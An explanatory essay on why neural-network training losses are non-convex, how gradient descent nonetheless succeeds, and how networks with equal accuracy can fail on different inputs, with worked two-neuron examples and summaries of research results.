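# Non-convex training and the difficulty of characterising how deep networks fail

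## Training loss, convexity and what counts as a failure

A deep neural network is a function that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a score for each possible label. It learns how to do this through training rather than from rules written by a programmer. Training adjusts the network's many internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs on a set of examples are close to the correct ones. Networks trained this way drive cars and write software, but they also fail on some inputs, including some that look easy to a person.

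It would help to know in advance which inputs will make a deep network fail, but this has proved hard. A common explanation starts from the fact that the training loss is non-convex, which means, very roughly, that its graph has many dips and ridges instead of a single bowl. A trained network is usually also non-convex as a function of its input, and a search for failures varies the input, after training has stopped.

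### What a network computes and how training works

A neuron, the smallest part of a network, computes σ(w·x + b) in the notation of *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025). It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and applies a fixed activation function σ to the total. A popular choice for σ is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative totals into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The last layer usually just takes weighted sums. Because ReLU consists of two straight pieces, a network of ReLU neurons is piecewise linear, which means that its input space divides into regions and the slope of the output changes only at the borders between them.

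Write θ for all the weights together, constants included, and f(x; θ) for the network's output on input x. Training needs n examples, each an input xᵢ with its right answer yᵢ, and a loss function ℓ that measures how far an output lies from the right answer (the squared difference, say). The training loss is the average over the examples:

L(θ) = (1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ)]

Gradient descent lowers this average step by step. The gradient ∇L(θ) is a list of slopes, one per weight, and each slope gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight grows. The algorithm moves every weight a little way against its slope:

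new θ = θ − h · ∇L(θ)

Here h is the step size. Suppose a toy loss has a single weight, L(θ) = θ², and training starts at θ = 3, where the slope is 6. With h = 0.1, the first two steps move θ to 2.4 and then 1.92, towards the minimum at zero. With h = 1.1, the first step moves θ to −3.6, further from the minimum than where it started. Real training sets can hold millions of examples, which makes the full gradient slow to compute, so in practice each step uses a small random batch. The batch gradient is noisy but equals the full gradient on average.

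### What convexity buys

A function g is convex if, for any two points u and v and any t between 0 and 1,

g(tu + (1 − t)v) ≤ t·g(u) + (1 − t)·g(v)

In a picture, the graph never rises above the straight line that joins two of its points. For a function with a gradient, this is the same as a second inequality:

g(v) ≥ g(u) + ∇g(u)·(v − u) for all u and v

The right-hand side uses only the value and slope of g at one point u, yet it bounds g from below everywhere. Rosenberg, in *Extreme Abridgement of Boyd and Vandenberghe’s Convex Optimization*, calls this perhaps the most important property of convex functions. If the gradient at u is zero, the last term vanishes and g(v) ≥ g(u) for every v, so u is a global minimum. Without convexity, a point of zero gradient might instead be a local minimum that is not global, a local maximum, or a saddle, which slopes up in some directions and down in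 others. Convexity also limits how far gradient descent can be from the minimum value after k steps. According to Petersen and Zech, if a convex function has a minimum and its gradient does not change too abruptly, the gap is at most a constant divided by k, provided the step size is fixed and small enough.

Duality also lets us prove how good an answer is before anyone has found the best one. For example, to minimise x² subject to x ≥ 1, we can choose a number λ ≥ 0, which acts as a penalty for breaking the constraint, and minimise x² + λ(1 − x) over all x. For every allowed x the added term is zero or negative, so the new minimum cannot exceed the original one. The new minimum is at x = λ/2, where the expression equals λ − λ²/4. Setting λ = 2 gives 1, so x² cannot be less than 1 for any allowed x. If the best x found so far is 1.1, with value 1.21, no allowed x can improve on it by more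 than 0.21.

This lower bound is valid whether or not the problem is convex. *Convex Optimization*, by Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel, explains that the best bound of this sort usually equals the true minimum when the problem is convex, but need not in general. For a non-convex problem, a gap may therefore remain between the best answer found and the best bound, and we cannot tell from the gap alone whether the answer or the bound is poor.

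### Two kinds of non-convexity

A network f(x; θ) depends on its input x and its weights θ. Training varies the weights while holding the data fixed, and weight-space non-convexity means that the training loss is non-convex in θ. A search for failures varies the input while holding the weights fixed, and input-space non-convexity means that the trained network's output is non-convex in x. Ordinary deep networks have both properties, but concrete examples show that either can occur without the other.

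Amos, Xu and Kolter (2016), in *Input Convex Neural Networks*, designed networks whose output is convex in the input. They require the weights between successive hidden layers to be non-negative and the activation function to be convex and non-decreasing, as ReLU is. Each layer then preserves convexity, because a sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, and so is a convex, non-decreasing function of a convex function. Weights that act directly on the input may have any sign, and Amos and colleagues add connections from the input to the deeper layers to recover some of the flexibility lost through the restriction. Finding the input with the lowest output is then a convex problem, but training remains non-convex, as they note in a footnote.

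A network with one hidden layer gives the opposite case if that layer is frozen and only the output weights are trained. The output is linear in those weights, so the average squared error is a convex function of them. The trained network can still be non-convex in its input, because it adds and subtracts ReLUs. *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* (Pilanci and Ergen, 2020) shows that even training both layers of a two-layer ReLU network, with a standard penalty on large weights, is equivalent to solving a single convex program in a different set of variables. The solution yields a globally optimal network, but this is still an ordinary ReLU network that need not be convex in its input, so perfect optimisation would not by itself make its failures easier to locate.

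### Margins, failure sets and a two-neuron example

For a classifier, the margin m(x) is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. If a photograph of a cat scores 4.1 for "cat", 3.8 for "dog" and less for everything else, the margin is 0.3. The network is wrong when the margin is zero or negative.

The failure set is the set of all inputs in a stated domain on which the network violates a stated property. If the property is correct classification, the set contains every x in the domain with m(x) ≤ 0. A wider domain or a stricter property can turn an empty failure set into a large one. The idea also applies to systems that do not classify. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) score each response of a language model for severity (one of their scores is its length) and count a failure when the score reaches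 or exceeds a threshold. The threshold minus the score serves as the margin.

A very small network is enough to show most of the difficulties. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and two ReLU neurons. Suppose the same class is correct everywhere on that square, and that the margin is

m(x) = c − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2)

where c is a constant. With c = 2.5 the smallest margin on the square is 0.5, so the network never fails and its failure set is empty. With c = 1.5 the smallest margin is −0.5. The network is then right at the centre of the square, where the margin is 1.5, and wrong at x = (1, 0), where each neuron outputs 1.

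This margin is non-convex in the input, as three points show. It equals c at (−1, 0) and c − 2 at (1, 0), so the straight line between them has height c − 1 at the midpoint, (0, 0). The margin there is c, which lies above the line. The non-convexity comes from the minus signs in front of the two neurons, which are the negative weights that Amos and colleagues forbid.

### Average error and the worst case

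Researchers usually evaluate a trained network on a test set, a collection of examples kept out of training. If those examples come from the same source as future inputs, the network's error rate on them estimates its error rate on future inputs. An error rate of 1% means that an input from that source has about a 1% chance of falling in the failure set, but it doesn't determine where that set lies or how close it comes to any given input.

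Worst-case performance depends instead on the smallest margin over a whole region of inputs. If that margin is positive, the network makes no error anywhere in the region, however unlikely the input. A network can do very well on average and still do badly in the worst case. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes software agents that matched people on average at finding a goal in mazes but failed completely on some surprisingly simple ones. Random sampling almost never found such mazes, but a deliberate search did. The paper also shows an adversarial example, a photograph of a sloth that a classifier labels a race car after each pixel is changed by at most 0.0078.

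One might reply that a failure too rare for any test to catch is too rare to matter. That depends on how many inputs the system will meet. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that evaluations of language models typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, whereas deployed models process billions a day. A language model may answer the same query differently each time, so they give each query a probability of producing the bad behaviour, and from those probabilities they define several measures of risk. Worst-query risk is the highest probability among the n queries that users send. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad output when the model answers each query once:

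1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Suppose every query has a one-in-a-million chance of failing. A test of 1,000 queries will then have no failures 99.9% of the time, but a million queries in use will have about a 63% chance of producing at least one. At large scale, rare failures can therefore determine whether a system is acceptable, even to someone who cares only about failures that will actually happen.

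### Predicting, finding, counting and ruling out

"Understanding how a network fails" can mean at least four things, and a method that achieves one of them may be useless for another.

Average scores are a poor guide to predicting, before a network is run, whether it will fail on a particular input or task. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) notes that the language model DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, but that this score supports no informed estimate for a single problem, even one that is plainly easy or plainly hard. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) makes the same point with a high jumper. Knowing that an athlete clears two metres is more useful than knowing that the athlete has cleared 85% of all attempts. Zhou and colleagues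 accordingly rate tasks on 18 scales of difficulty and models on matching scales of ability. For example, a model with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) should fail a task with demands (0, 4, 1, 0), because its second ability is too low. Predictors that use such ratings did better than the alternatives Zhou and colleagues tried, especially on unfamiliar tasks, though their predictions can still be wrong.

Finding a failure means producing one input from the failure set, which proves that the set is not empty. A search that finds no failure proves very little, because a stronger search might have found one, and Kohli and colleagues state that no amount of testing can give a formal guarantee. Engineers who test vehicles and other software-controlled machines also distinguish searching for any failure from searching for the most likely one, and both from estimating the probability of failure (*A Survey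 of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2020).

The probability of failure depends on a distribution over inputs, which somebody has to choose. Adversarial search does not supply one. Eshra and colleagues observe that automated attacks on language models concentrate on prompts that make the model fail, so they show how it fails but not how often it would fail on prompts from an independent source. Their own estimates varied substantially across prompt distributions, and they warn against reading these estimates as failure rates in actual use.

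Ruling out failures means proving that the failure set is empty. This is the job of a verifier, a program that tries either to prove a property for every input in a region or to find a counterexample. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) note that a yes-or-no answer is too little information for choosing between models, for example, because a network with one unsafe input gets the same verdict as a network with a great many. They count the unsafe inputs instead. But a proof that no failure exists covers inputs that nobody has tried, which no finite test can do. It also does not require the exact worst case. For the two-neuron network with c = 2.5, proving that the margin never drops below 0.1 would rule out failure just as well as proving the true minimum, 0.5.

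## Why the training loss is non-convex and why training still works

Many settings of a network's weights compute the same function, but the setting halfway between two of them usually computes a different one. That alone makes the training loss non-convex. Gradient descent still brings large networks to a very low loss, and researchers can partly explain why, mostly for networks much simpler than those in use.

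### Swapping two neurons

In the two-neuron example, one hidden neuron has input weights (1, 1) and the other has (1, −1). Call this setting of the weights θA, and let θB be the setting in which the two neurons have exchanged weights. Both settings give the same margin, because the order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter. But averaging (1, 1) with (1, −1) gives (1, 0) for each neuron, and the margin becomes

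c − 2ReLU(x1)

At the input (0, 1), θA and θB both give c − 1, while their average gives c.

Now suppose that the right answers in the training data are the values of the original margin, and that (0, 1) is one of the examples. The loss is zero at θA and at θB but positive halfway between them, so it is non-convex. If (0, 1) is the only example and we use squared error, we can follow the loss all the way across. A fraction t of the way from θA to θB, the loss is

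(1 − |1 − 2t|)²

It climbs from 0 to 0.25 a quarter of the way along, reaches 1 at the midpoint, and falls back to 0.

The same construction works in larger networks. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, explains that reordering the neurons of any hidden layer, and the next layer's weights to match, leaves the network's function unchanged. This property is called permutation symmetry. A layer of d neurons has d! orderings, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for 20 neurons, and the counts multiply across layers. ReLU networks also have a continuous symmetry. For example, doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weight leaves the function unchanged, because ReLU(2z) = 2ReLU(z).

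None of this makes training hard by itself, because the copies are all equally good and gradient descent only has to reach one. The difficulty comes from points where gradient descent stops, or nearly stops, while the loss is still above its minimum.

### Saddle points and local minima

A network with one input, one hidden neuron and no activation function computes w₂·w₁·x. If the only training example is x = 1 with right answer 1, the squared error is

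L = (w₁w₂ − 1)²

At w₁ = w₂ = 0 the loss is 1 and both slopes are zero. The loss falls to (1 − s²)² if both weights move to a small value s, but rises to (1 + s²)² if one moves to s and the other to −s, so the origin is a saddle. Gradient descent escapes the saddle unless it starts exactly on the line w₁ = −w₂.

The usual tool for classifying such points is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues measure how the surface curves along a set of perpendicular directions. A negative eigenvalue, like the one at the saddle above, means the surface curves downwards in some direction. If we add another layer, so that the loss is (w₁w₂w₃ − 1)², the origin is still a saddle, but every second derivative there is zero, so the Hessian doesn't show which directions lead down. The surface near the origin is also much flatter. With all weights at 0.01, each slope is about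 −0.02 in the two-weight network and −0.0002 in the three-weight one, so gradient descent can spend a long time there before the loss visibly drops.

A spurious local minimum is worse than a saddle because the loss does not fall in any direction nearby, so small steps cannot reveal a better point elsewhere. Local maxima are not a concern, because Ding, Li and Sun (2026) prove in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* that the loss has none, except at points where it is flat all around.

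### Training is hard in the worst case

Blum and Rivest, in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, gave strong reason to doubt that any algorithm, even one cleverer than gradient descent, could always find the global minimum quickly. Their network has n binary inputs, two hidden nodes and one output node, and each node gives one of two outputs depending on whether a weighted sum passes a threshold. Deciding whether any weights classify all the training examples correctly is NP-complete. We can check a proposed set of weights quickly, but a fast method that always found one would also give us fast methods for a large family of problems that have no known fast method, including a version of the travelling salesman problem.

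Blum and Rivest's proof translates a puzzle called set splitting into a training set. Given some objects and some groups of those objects, the puzzle is to divide the objects into two parts so that neither contains a whole group. Blum and Rivest use one input coordinate per object and label the origin positive. Each object gets a negative point with a 1 in its own coordinate and 0 elsewhere, and each group gets a positive point with a 1 in each member's coordinate and 0 elsewhere.

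Each hidden node cuts the space with a plane. A few extra examples ensure that at least one of the two planes cuts each negative point off from the origin, and that neither plane cuts off a positive point. An object goes in part one if the first plane cuts off its point, and in part two otherwise. If a whole group landed in one part, a single plane would cut off all its members' points, meaning that their weighted sums all fall below that plane's threshold. The threshold is negative, because the origin has a weighted sum of zero and lies above it. Adding numbers below a negative threshold gives a number that is lower still, so the plane would also cut off the sum of the members' points. But that sum is the group's positive point, which neither plane can cut off. Suitable weights therefore always yield a valid division. Blum and Rivest also show that a valid division always yields suitable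 weights, so a method that always trained this network quickly would also let us always solve the puzzle quickly.

Replacing the thresholds with smoother units doesn't remove the difficulty. DasGupta (1995) proved a similar result for a three-node network with a continuous, piecewise-linear activation function. *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete* (Abrahamsen et al.) showed that training in general is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Most researchers expect that problem to be harder than anything in NP.

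These theorems concern the worst data set for a given network, and the same data may be easy for a different one. In an example from Blum and Rivest, training their network is again NP-complete when the output node computes exclusive-or and inputs may take three values. But a single threshold node can fit any data that this network can, once we give it the products of all pairs of inputs, and linear programming finds its weights in polynomial time. Training also takes polynomial time if the number of inputs is fixed, as DasGupta notes, and *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (2026) identifies tractable cases among ReLU networks in which each hidden neuron feeds at most one other. So there is probably no fast algorithm that always trains a given network perfectly, but this doesn't mean that the data sets people use are hard to fit.

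### Landscapes with and without bad minima

One way to explain why training works is to prove that bad minima do not exist. *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (Kawaguchi, 2016) does this for deep linear networks, which have many layers of weights but no activation function. For squared error and any depth or width, every local minimum is global and every other point of zero gradient is a saddle. The proof assumes mild conditions on the data, for instance that no input coordinate is an exact linear combination of the others and that there are no more outputs than inputs. Kawaguchi also proved that all such networks with two or more hidden layers have saddles whose Hessian has no negative eigenvalue, like the one in the three-weight example, but that networks with one hidden layer do not.

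A deep linear network can only compute linear functions, so the theorem isolates the effect of multiplying layers of weights together. Kawaguchi extends it to ReLU networks by assuming that each path from input to output is switched on or off at random, with the same probability for every path and independently of the inputs and weights. In an actual ReLU network, the inputs and weights determine which paths are on. In the two-neuron example, the neuron with weights (1, 1) is on at the input (0, 1) because 0 + 1 is positive. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, add that the linear theorem does not carry over from squared error to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. They also criticise an older argument, from the physics of disordered magnets, that bad local minima become exponentially rare in high dimensions. They object that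 it assumes certain variables are independent, which nobody has verified for practical networks.

The hope turned out to be false for real ReLU networks. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, used a teacher-student set-up, in which a student network is trained to match the outputs of a fixed teacher network. Each network adds up the outputs of its ReLU neurons, and the teacher's weight vectors are perpendicular to one another and have length one. The loss is the average squared error over all inputs from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, so there is no shortage of data. If the student has at least as many neurons as the teacher, it can match the teacher perfectly, so the global minimum of the loss is zero.

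Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent until it had almost stopped at a positive loss. They then used a computer to calculate guaranteed bounds on the gradient, the curvature and the rate at which the curvature changes. These bounds proved that a true local minimum lay very close to the stopping point, and that its loss was too high for it to be global. This proved that such spurious minima exist for every size from 6 to 20 neurons. With student and teacher equally wide, the share of 1,000 runs that ended in one rose from 0.3% at 6 neurons to 34.6% at 10 and 94% at 20.

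*Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026) describes these traps in a version of the set-up where the loss depends only on the overlaps (dot products) between the student's weight vectors and the teacher's, and among the student's own. The paper derives equations for these overlaps that do not involve the number of inputs. The final losses of failed runs cluster at discrete levels, and each level corresponds to how many student neurons point away from the teacher neurons they should match. The other student neurons adjust to offset the resulting error until the gradient vanishes, so nothing pushes the misdirected neurons to turn round.

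Huang and colleagues then ran 10,000 random starts with a teacher of 17 neurons. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended at each level. Runs with zero misdirected neurons reached the global minimum. About 4% of runs with 17 student neurons and 19% with 18 ended at none of these levels.

| Misdirected neurons | 17 student neurons | 18 student neurons | 19 student neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
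| 0 | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

Adding one neuron eliminates the traps with one misdirected neuron but not those with more, and adding two eliminates nearly all traps. The trend is more reliable than the exact rates. In the same paper's comparison of training methods, plain gradient descent with two extra neurons reached the global minimum in 77.50% of runs, compared with 99.48% when the student's output weights were also trained. Safran and Shamir found that 20.9% of runs at this size were trapped with one extra neuron and none with two.

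### What extra neurons change

An over-parameterised network has more weights than it needs. In the teacher-student experiments, the size of the teacher determines how many it needs. More often, the number of training examples does, and a large network can fit them all exactly with weights to spare.

Ding and colleagues explain why extra neurons help in networks with one hidden layer and smooth activation functions. If training is stuck at a local minimum, we can replace one hidden neuron with two copies that have the same input weights and share its output weight in proportions λ and 1 − λ. This leaves the function and its loss unchanged, and every choice of λ gives another point of zero gradient. But the two copies' input weights can now change separately. If we choose these changes so that their first-order effects on the output cancel, only a curvature term remains. Its sign depends on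 whether λ and 1 − λ are both positive or one of them is negative. Unless the curvature is zero, some choices of λ therefore allow the loss to decrease, and the original local minimum becomes a flat region that contains saddles.

Widening the student does not always remove spurious minima, though. In *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections*, Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) constructed a teacher with two inputs and only three hidden neurons for which spurious minima exist at every student width from three upwards. They also showed that a skip connection, which adds a trainable linear function of the input directly to the output, can remove such minima. It works because ReLU(z) = |z|/2 + z/2, so a ReLU network is the sum of a network of absolute values and a linear function. The skip connection gives the linear part separate weights, so the same weights no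 longer have to fit both parts. The guarantee holds for students at least as wide as the teacher, with Gaussian inputs, provided the teacher's weight vectors lie in a plane and its output weights are positive. It covers only minima at which the student's output weights are not negative.

Petzka and Sminchisescu (2018) proved in *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks* that networks with sigmoid activation functions, which are smooth and S-shaped, can have spurious minima even when some layer has more neurons than there are training examples. But one can leave these minima without going uphill. For example, the function x²(1 − y²) has a local minimum with value zero at every point where x = 0 and y is between −1 and 1, but we can move along that line past y = 1 and then change x to reach negative values. Petzka and Sminchisescu show that all spurious minima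 are of this kind if the layers after the very wide one never get wider towards the output. Gradient descent could still stop on such a line. They conclude that the shape of the loss cannot by itself explain why training succeeds, and that an explanation must also consider the starting weights, the noise in the batch gradients or the data.

### Low-loss paths between solutions

Extra neurons also connect solutions that would otherwise be isolated. In the two-neuron example, neuron A has input weights (1, 1), neuron B has (1, −1), and both have output weight −1. We add a neuron C with output weight zero, so we can set its input weights to (1, 1) without changing the network's output. We then gradually shift A's output weight to C, keeping the total at −1. A no longer affects the output, so we can change its input weights to (1, −1) and shift B's output weight to it in the same way. Finally,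 we change B's input weights to (1, 1) and shift C's output weight to B. A and B have now swapped places, and the margin, and therefore the loss, has stayed constant throughout.

Without the spare neuron there is no such path, provided the data determine the margin on the whole square. The margin has a crease along each of the lines x1 + x2 = 0 and x1 − x2 = 0, and each neuron has to produce one of them. To move from one line to the other, a neuron has to pass through positions where it matches neither. *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape* (Eshima and Yamada, 2026) proves a similar result for ReLU networks with a single input. The global minima form two separate pieces when the network has two hidden neurons and one connected set when it has three or more.

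In large networks, researchers found such paths by experiment before anyone had a general proof, and called the phenomenon mode connectivity. Crisostomi recounts that Garipov and colleagues joined separately trained networks by a path of two straight segments along which accuracy stayed high, while Draxler and colleagues found paths along which both training and test loss were essentially flat. A stricter test is whether the loss stays low along a single straight line between two solutions. This is usually measured by the loss barrier, which is the highest loss on the line minus the average loss at its two ends. The barrier is 1 for the swapped networks when (0, 1) is the only example. Frankle and colleagues trained copies of a network from the same starting weights but with the data in a different order. When the copies split off from a shared run after an early point in training, they ended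 up with almost no barrier between them.

Networks with different starting weights usually have a barrier between them, and permutation symmetry is a major reason. One remedy is to match the neurons of the two networks by comparing their activations on the same data, then reorder one network to fit the other before averaging their weights. For θA and θB, this undoes the swap and removes the barrier. Entezari and colleagues conjectured that, after suitable reordering, most solutions found by training lie in a single region with no barriers between them.

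As Huang and Deng report, Nguyen proved that in sufficiently over-parameterised deep networks with piecewise-linear activations, the weight settings with loss below any given level form a connected set. A path therefore exists from any starting point to a near-optimal solution along which the loss never rises above its starting value. The theorem does not guarantee that gradient descent will find such a path, and it may require wider networks than those used in practice.

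### Very wide networks

Extremely wide networks are easier to analyse, because their training becomes nearly convex. Close to its starting weights θ₀, a network is approximately linear in its weights:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

where the gradient is with respect to the weights. If this were exact, the squared error would be a convex function of θ, just as it is when we freeze the hidden layer and train only the output weights. In a wider network each weight has to move less to fit the data, so the approximation improves. Several groups have proved that, under suitable conditions, gradient descent on such a network fits every training example.

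The drawback is that the hidden neurons hardly change. Huang and Deng call this the "lazy" regime because the network barely learns new features of its input. Pilanci and Ergen point to experiments in which the approximation could not fully explain the performance of ordinary networks.

Another kind of analysis lets the neurons move but describes the network by the distribution of its neurons instead of a numbered list. The output is a weighted sum over this distribution, so averaging two distributions averages their outputs. Swapped networks such as θA and θB have the same distribution, so they are no longer two points with a ridge between them. Under further conditions, gradient descent reaches the global minimum as the number of neurons goes to infinity. But as Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli point out, such limits give little guidance on how wide a finite network has to be.

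### Training two layers as a convex problem

Pilanci and Ergen's convex program for two-layer ReLU networks, by contrast, is exact at finite width. It relies on the fact that, on a fixed training set, a ReLU neuron is a linear function switched on for some examples and off for others, and only finitely many on-off patterns are possible. With the two training inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) there are four patterns, since a neuron can be on or off for each input. The neuron with weights (1, 1) is on for both, and the neuron with weights (1, −1) is on only for (1, 0).

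The convex problem has a slot for each pattern. Each slot holds two weight vectors, one for neurons that add to the output and one for neurons that subtract from it. Linear constraints ensure that each vector produces its slot's pattern on the data. With the patterns fixed, the network's outputs on the training data are linear in the unknown vectors, so the squared error is convex. The penalty on large weights becomes the sum of the vectors' lengths, which is also convex. The solution gives an ordinary network with one neuron for each non-zero vector. Permutation symmetry disappears because a neuron's place now depends on its pattern rather than its number, so θA and θB fill the same slots with the same vectors.

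The original problem and the convex one have the same minimum value if the network has enough neurons, and one more neuron than the number of training examples is always enough. The dual of the convex problem gives a lower bound on the loss, so we can measure how far above the minimum an ordinary training run ends.

The main limitation is the number of patterns. For n examples with r independent input coordinates it is at most

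2 · [C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + … + C(n − 1, r − 1)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With two coordinates this is only 2n. With ten coordinates and 1,000 examples it is about 5 × 10²¹. For fixed r the running time is polynomial in n, but the bound that Pilanci and Ergen give grows like n³ʳ, which is n³⁰ for ten coordinates. Exponential growth with the number of inputs is unavoidable unless P = NP, so the reformulation does not contradict the hardness results.

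In practice, users of the method solve the problem for a random sample of patterns. Pilanci and Ergen found that this often gave a lower loss than standard training. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) also samples patterns, citing a proof that this preserves the optimum under mild conditions. Another option is to require most weights to be zero, which according to *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (2025) reduces the number of patterns enough to make exact optimisation feasible on large data sets. Convex versions of deeper networks also exist, but nobody trains large language models with them. These versions grow exponentially in size, which makes exact solutions impractical beyond shallow networks, according to *Towards Provable and Scalable Training of Quantized Neural Networks with Ising Optimization* (2025).

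### Low loss and behaviour away from the data

All these results concern the value of the loss, which depends on the network's outputs on the training inputs and perhaps on the size of its weights. Two networks can agree on every training input and disagree elsewhere. If every training input in the two-neuron example satisfies |x2| ≤ |x1|, the original margin and c − 2ReLU(x1) agree on all the data, since both equal c − 2x1 when x1 is positive and c otherwise. The ridge between θA and θB then disappears, and their average is also a global minimum. But the two functions differ by 1 at (0, 1), and with c = 0.8 one network is wrong there and the other is right. A proof that training reaches a global minimum therefore does not determine which one it reaches.

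The teacher-student theorems avoid this ambiguity by averaging the loss over all Gaussian inputs, so a student with exactly zero loss has to match the teacher everywhere. Real training sets are finite, however, and even with unlimited data, a small but nonzero loss allows large errors on rare inputs. An error of 10 on one input in a million adds only 0.0001 to the mean squared error.

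## Networks that score the same but fail on different inputs

Different networks can fit the training data equally well, and the random seed partly determines which of them a training run reaches. The seed is the number from which a program generates its random choices, which in training are mainly the starting weights and the order of the examples.

D'Amour and colleagues (2020) introduced the term underspecification for this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. These models may fail on different inputs in real use, but an ordinary test set doesn't reveal the differences. They consider this a key reason why machine-learning systems often do unexpectedly badly once deployed.

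### How much two equally accurate networks can disagree

The two-neuron example with c = 1.5 fails only where x1 is at least 0.5. Its mirror image, with input weights (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), fails only where x1 is at most −0.5. If every training example has x1 strictly between −0.5 and 0.5, both networks classify all of them correctly. On inputs spread evenly over the square, each network misclassifies about 14%, but the two never misclassify the same input, so they disagree on about 28%.

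Wherever two classifiers give different answers, at least one of them is wrong, so the share of inputs they disagree on can't exceed the sum of their error rates. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) proves a version of this bound and gives a simple case that reaches it. Put 25 points at each corner of a square, and label two opposite corners positive and the other two negative. No straight line separates the classes, and the best linear classifiers get one corner wrong. There are four of these, one for each corner, and each has an error rate of 25%. Any two of them disagree on 50% of the points, the most the bound allows, and the prediction for every point depends on which classifier we choose.

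In a data set used to predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend, Marx and colleagues found a linear classifier that was 1% less accurate than the best one but gave a different prediction for over 17% of people. For 44% of people, the prediction depended on which classifier within that 1% margin was chosen.

Image classifiers trained on the same data share more of their errors. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet's labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. The networks misclassified 24.1% of the test images on average, and two of them typically disagreed on 16.0%, a third of the 48.2% possible if they never erred on the same image. When one network gets an image wrong, the other gives either a different answer or the same wrong one. Since they disagree on only 16.0% of all images, they must give the same wrong answer on at least 8.1%, which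 is at least a third of each network's errors.

The 50 networks had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test images, but their accuracies varied much more on some degraded versions, such as pixelated ones. In a medical experiment from the same paper, ten models that differed only in seed learned to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Their performance was similar on the usual test images but varied much more on images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data.

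### What else varies with the seed

Robustness to small input changes can vary far more than accuracy. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and stopped training each one when its test accuracy reached 99.4%. They gave a verifier five minutes per image to prove that changing each pixel by at most ε could not alter the network's answer. The table shows the results for 100 test images.

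| ε | Images proved robust, average over seeds | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The standard deviation of the accuracies was only 0.057 points. Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers on certified robustness. None of the papers reported confidence intervals, and their largest improvements, between 2 and 10 points, were all smaller than 28.9 points.

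These figures exaggerate how different the networks are. The average falls by about 30 points for each 0.001 increase in ε, so a seed that shifted every image's safe radius by 0.001 would move the score by one standard deviation. An image also counts as unproved if the verifier runs out of time, so some networks may have scored lower only because they were harder to verify. On a second task, detecting frost in pictures of Mars, the standard deviation was at most 11.8 points.

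Small differences between seeds still matter when researchers compare methods. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, simulated comparisons between medical-imaging models whose scores vary by about one percentage point from seed to seed. A one-point advantage was likely to be a false alarm however large the test set, because adding test images doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. The same problem affects language models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe with different seeds and reported a spread about twice as large as the error from having only 1,000 test questions.

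When language models are trained from scratch with different random seeds, their average scores often vary less than their individual answers. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, except for two runs whose training loss had spiked. But agreement on individual multiple-choice answers was only moderate, with a Cohen's κ of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If the models chose each of four options equally often, a κ of 0.5 would mean they gave the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. These small models get many questions wrong, which leaves plenty of room for disagreement.

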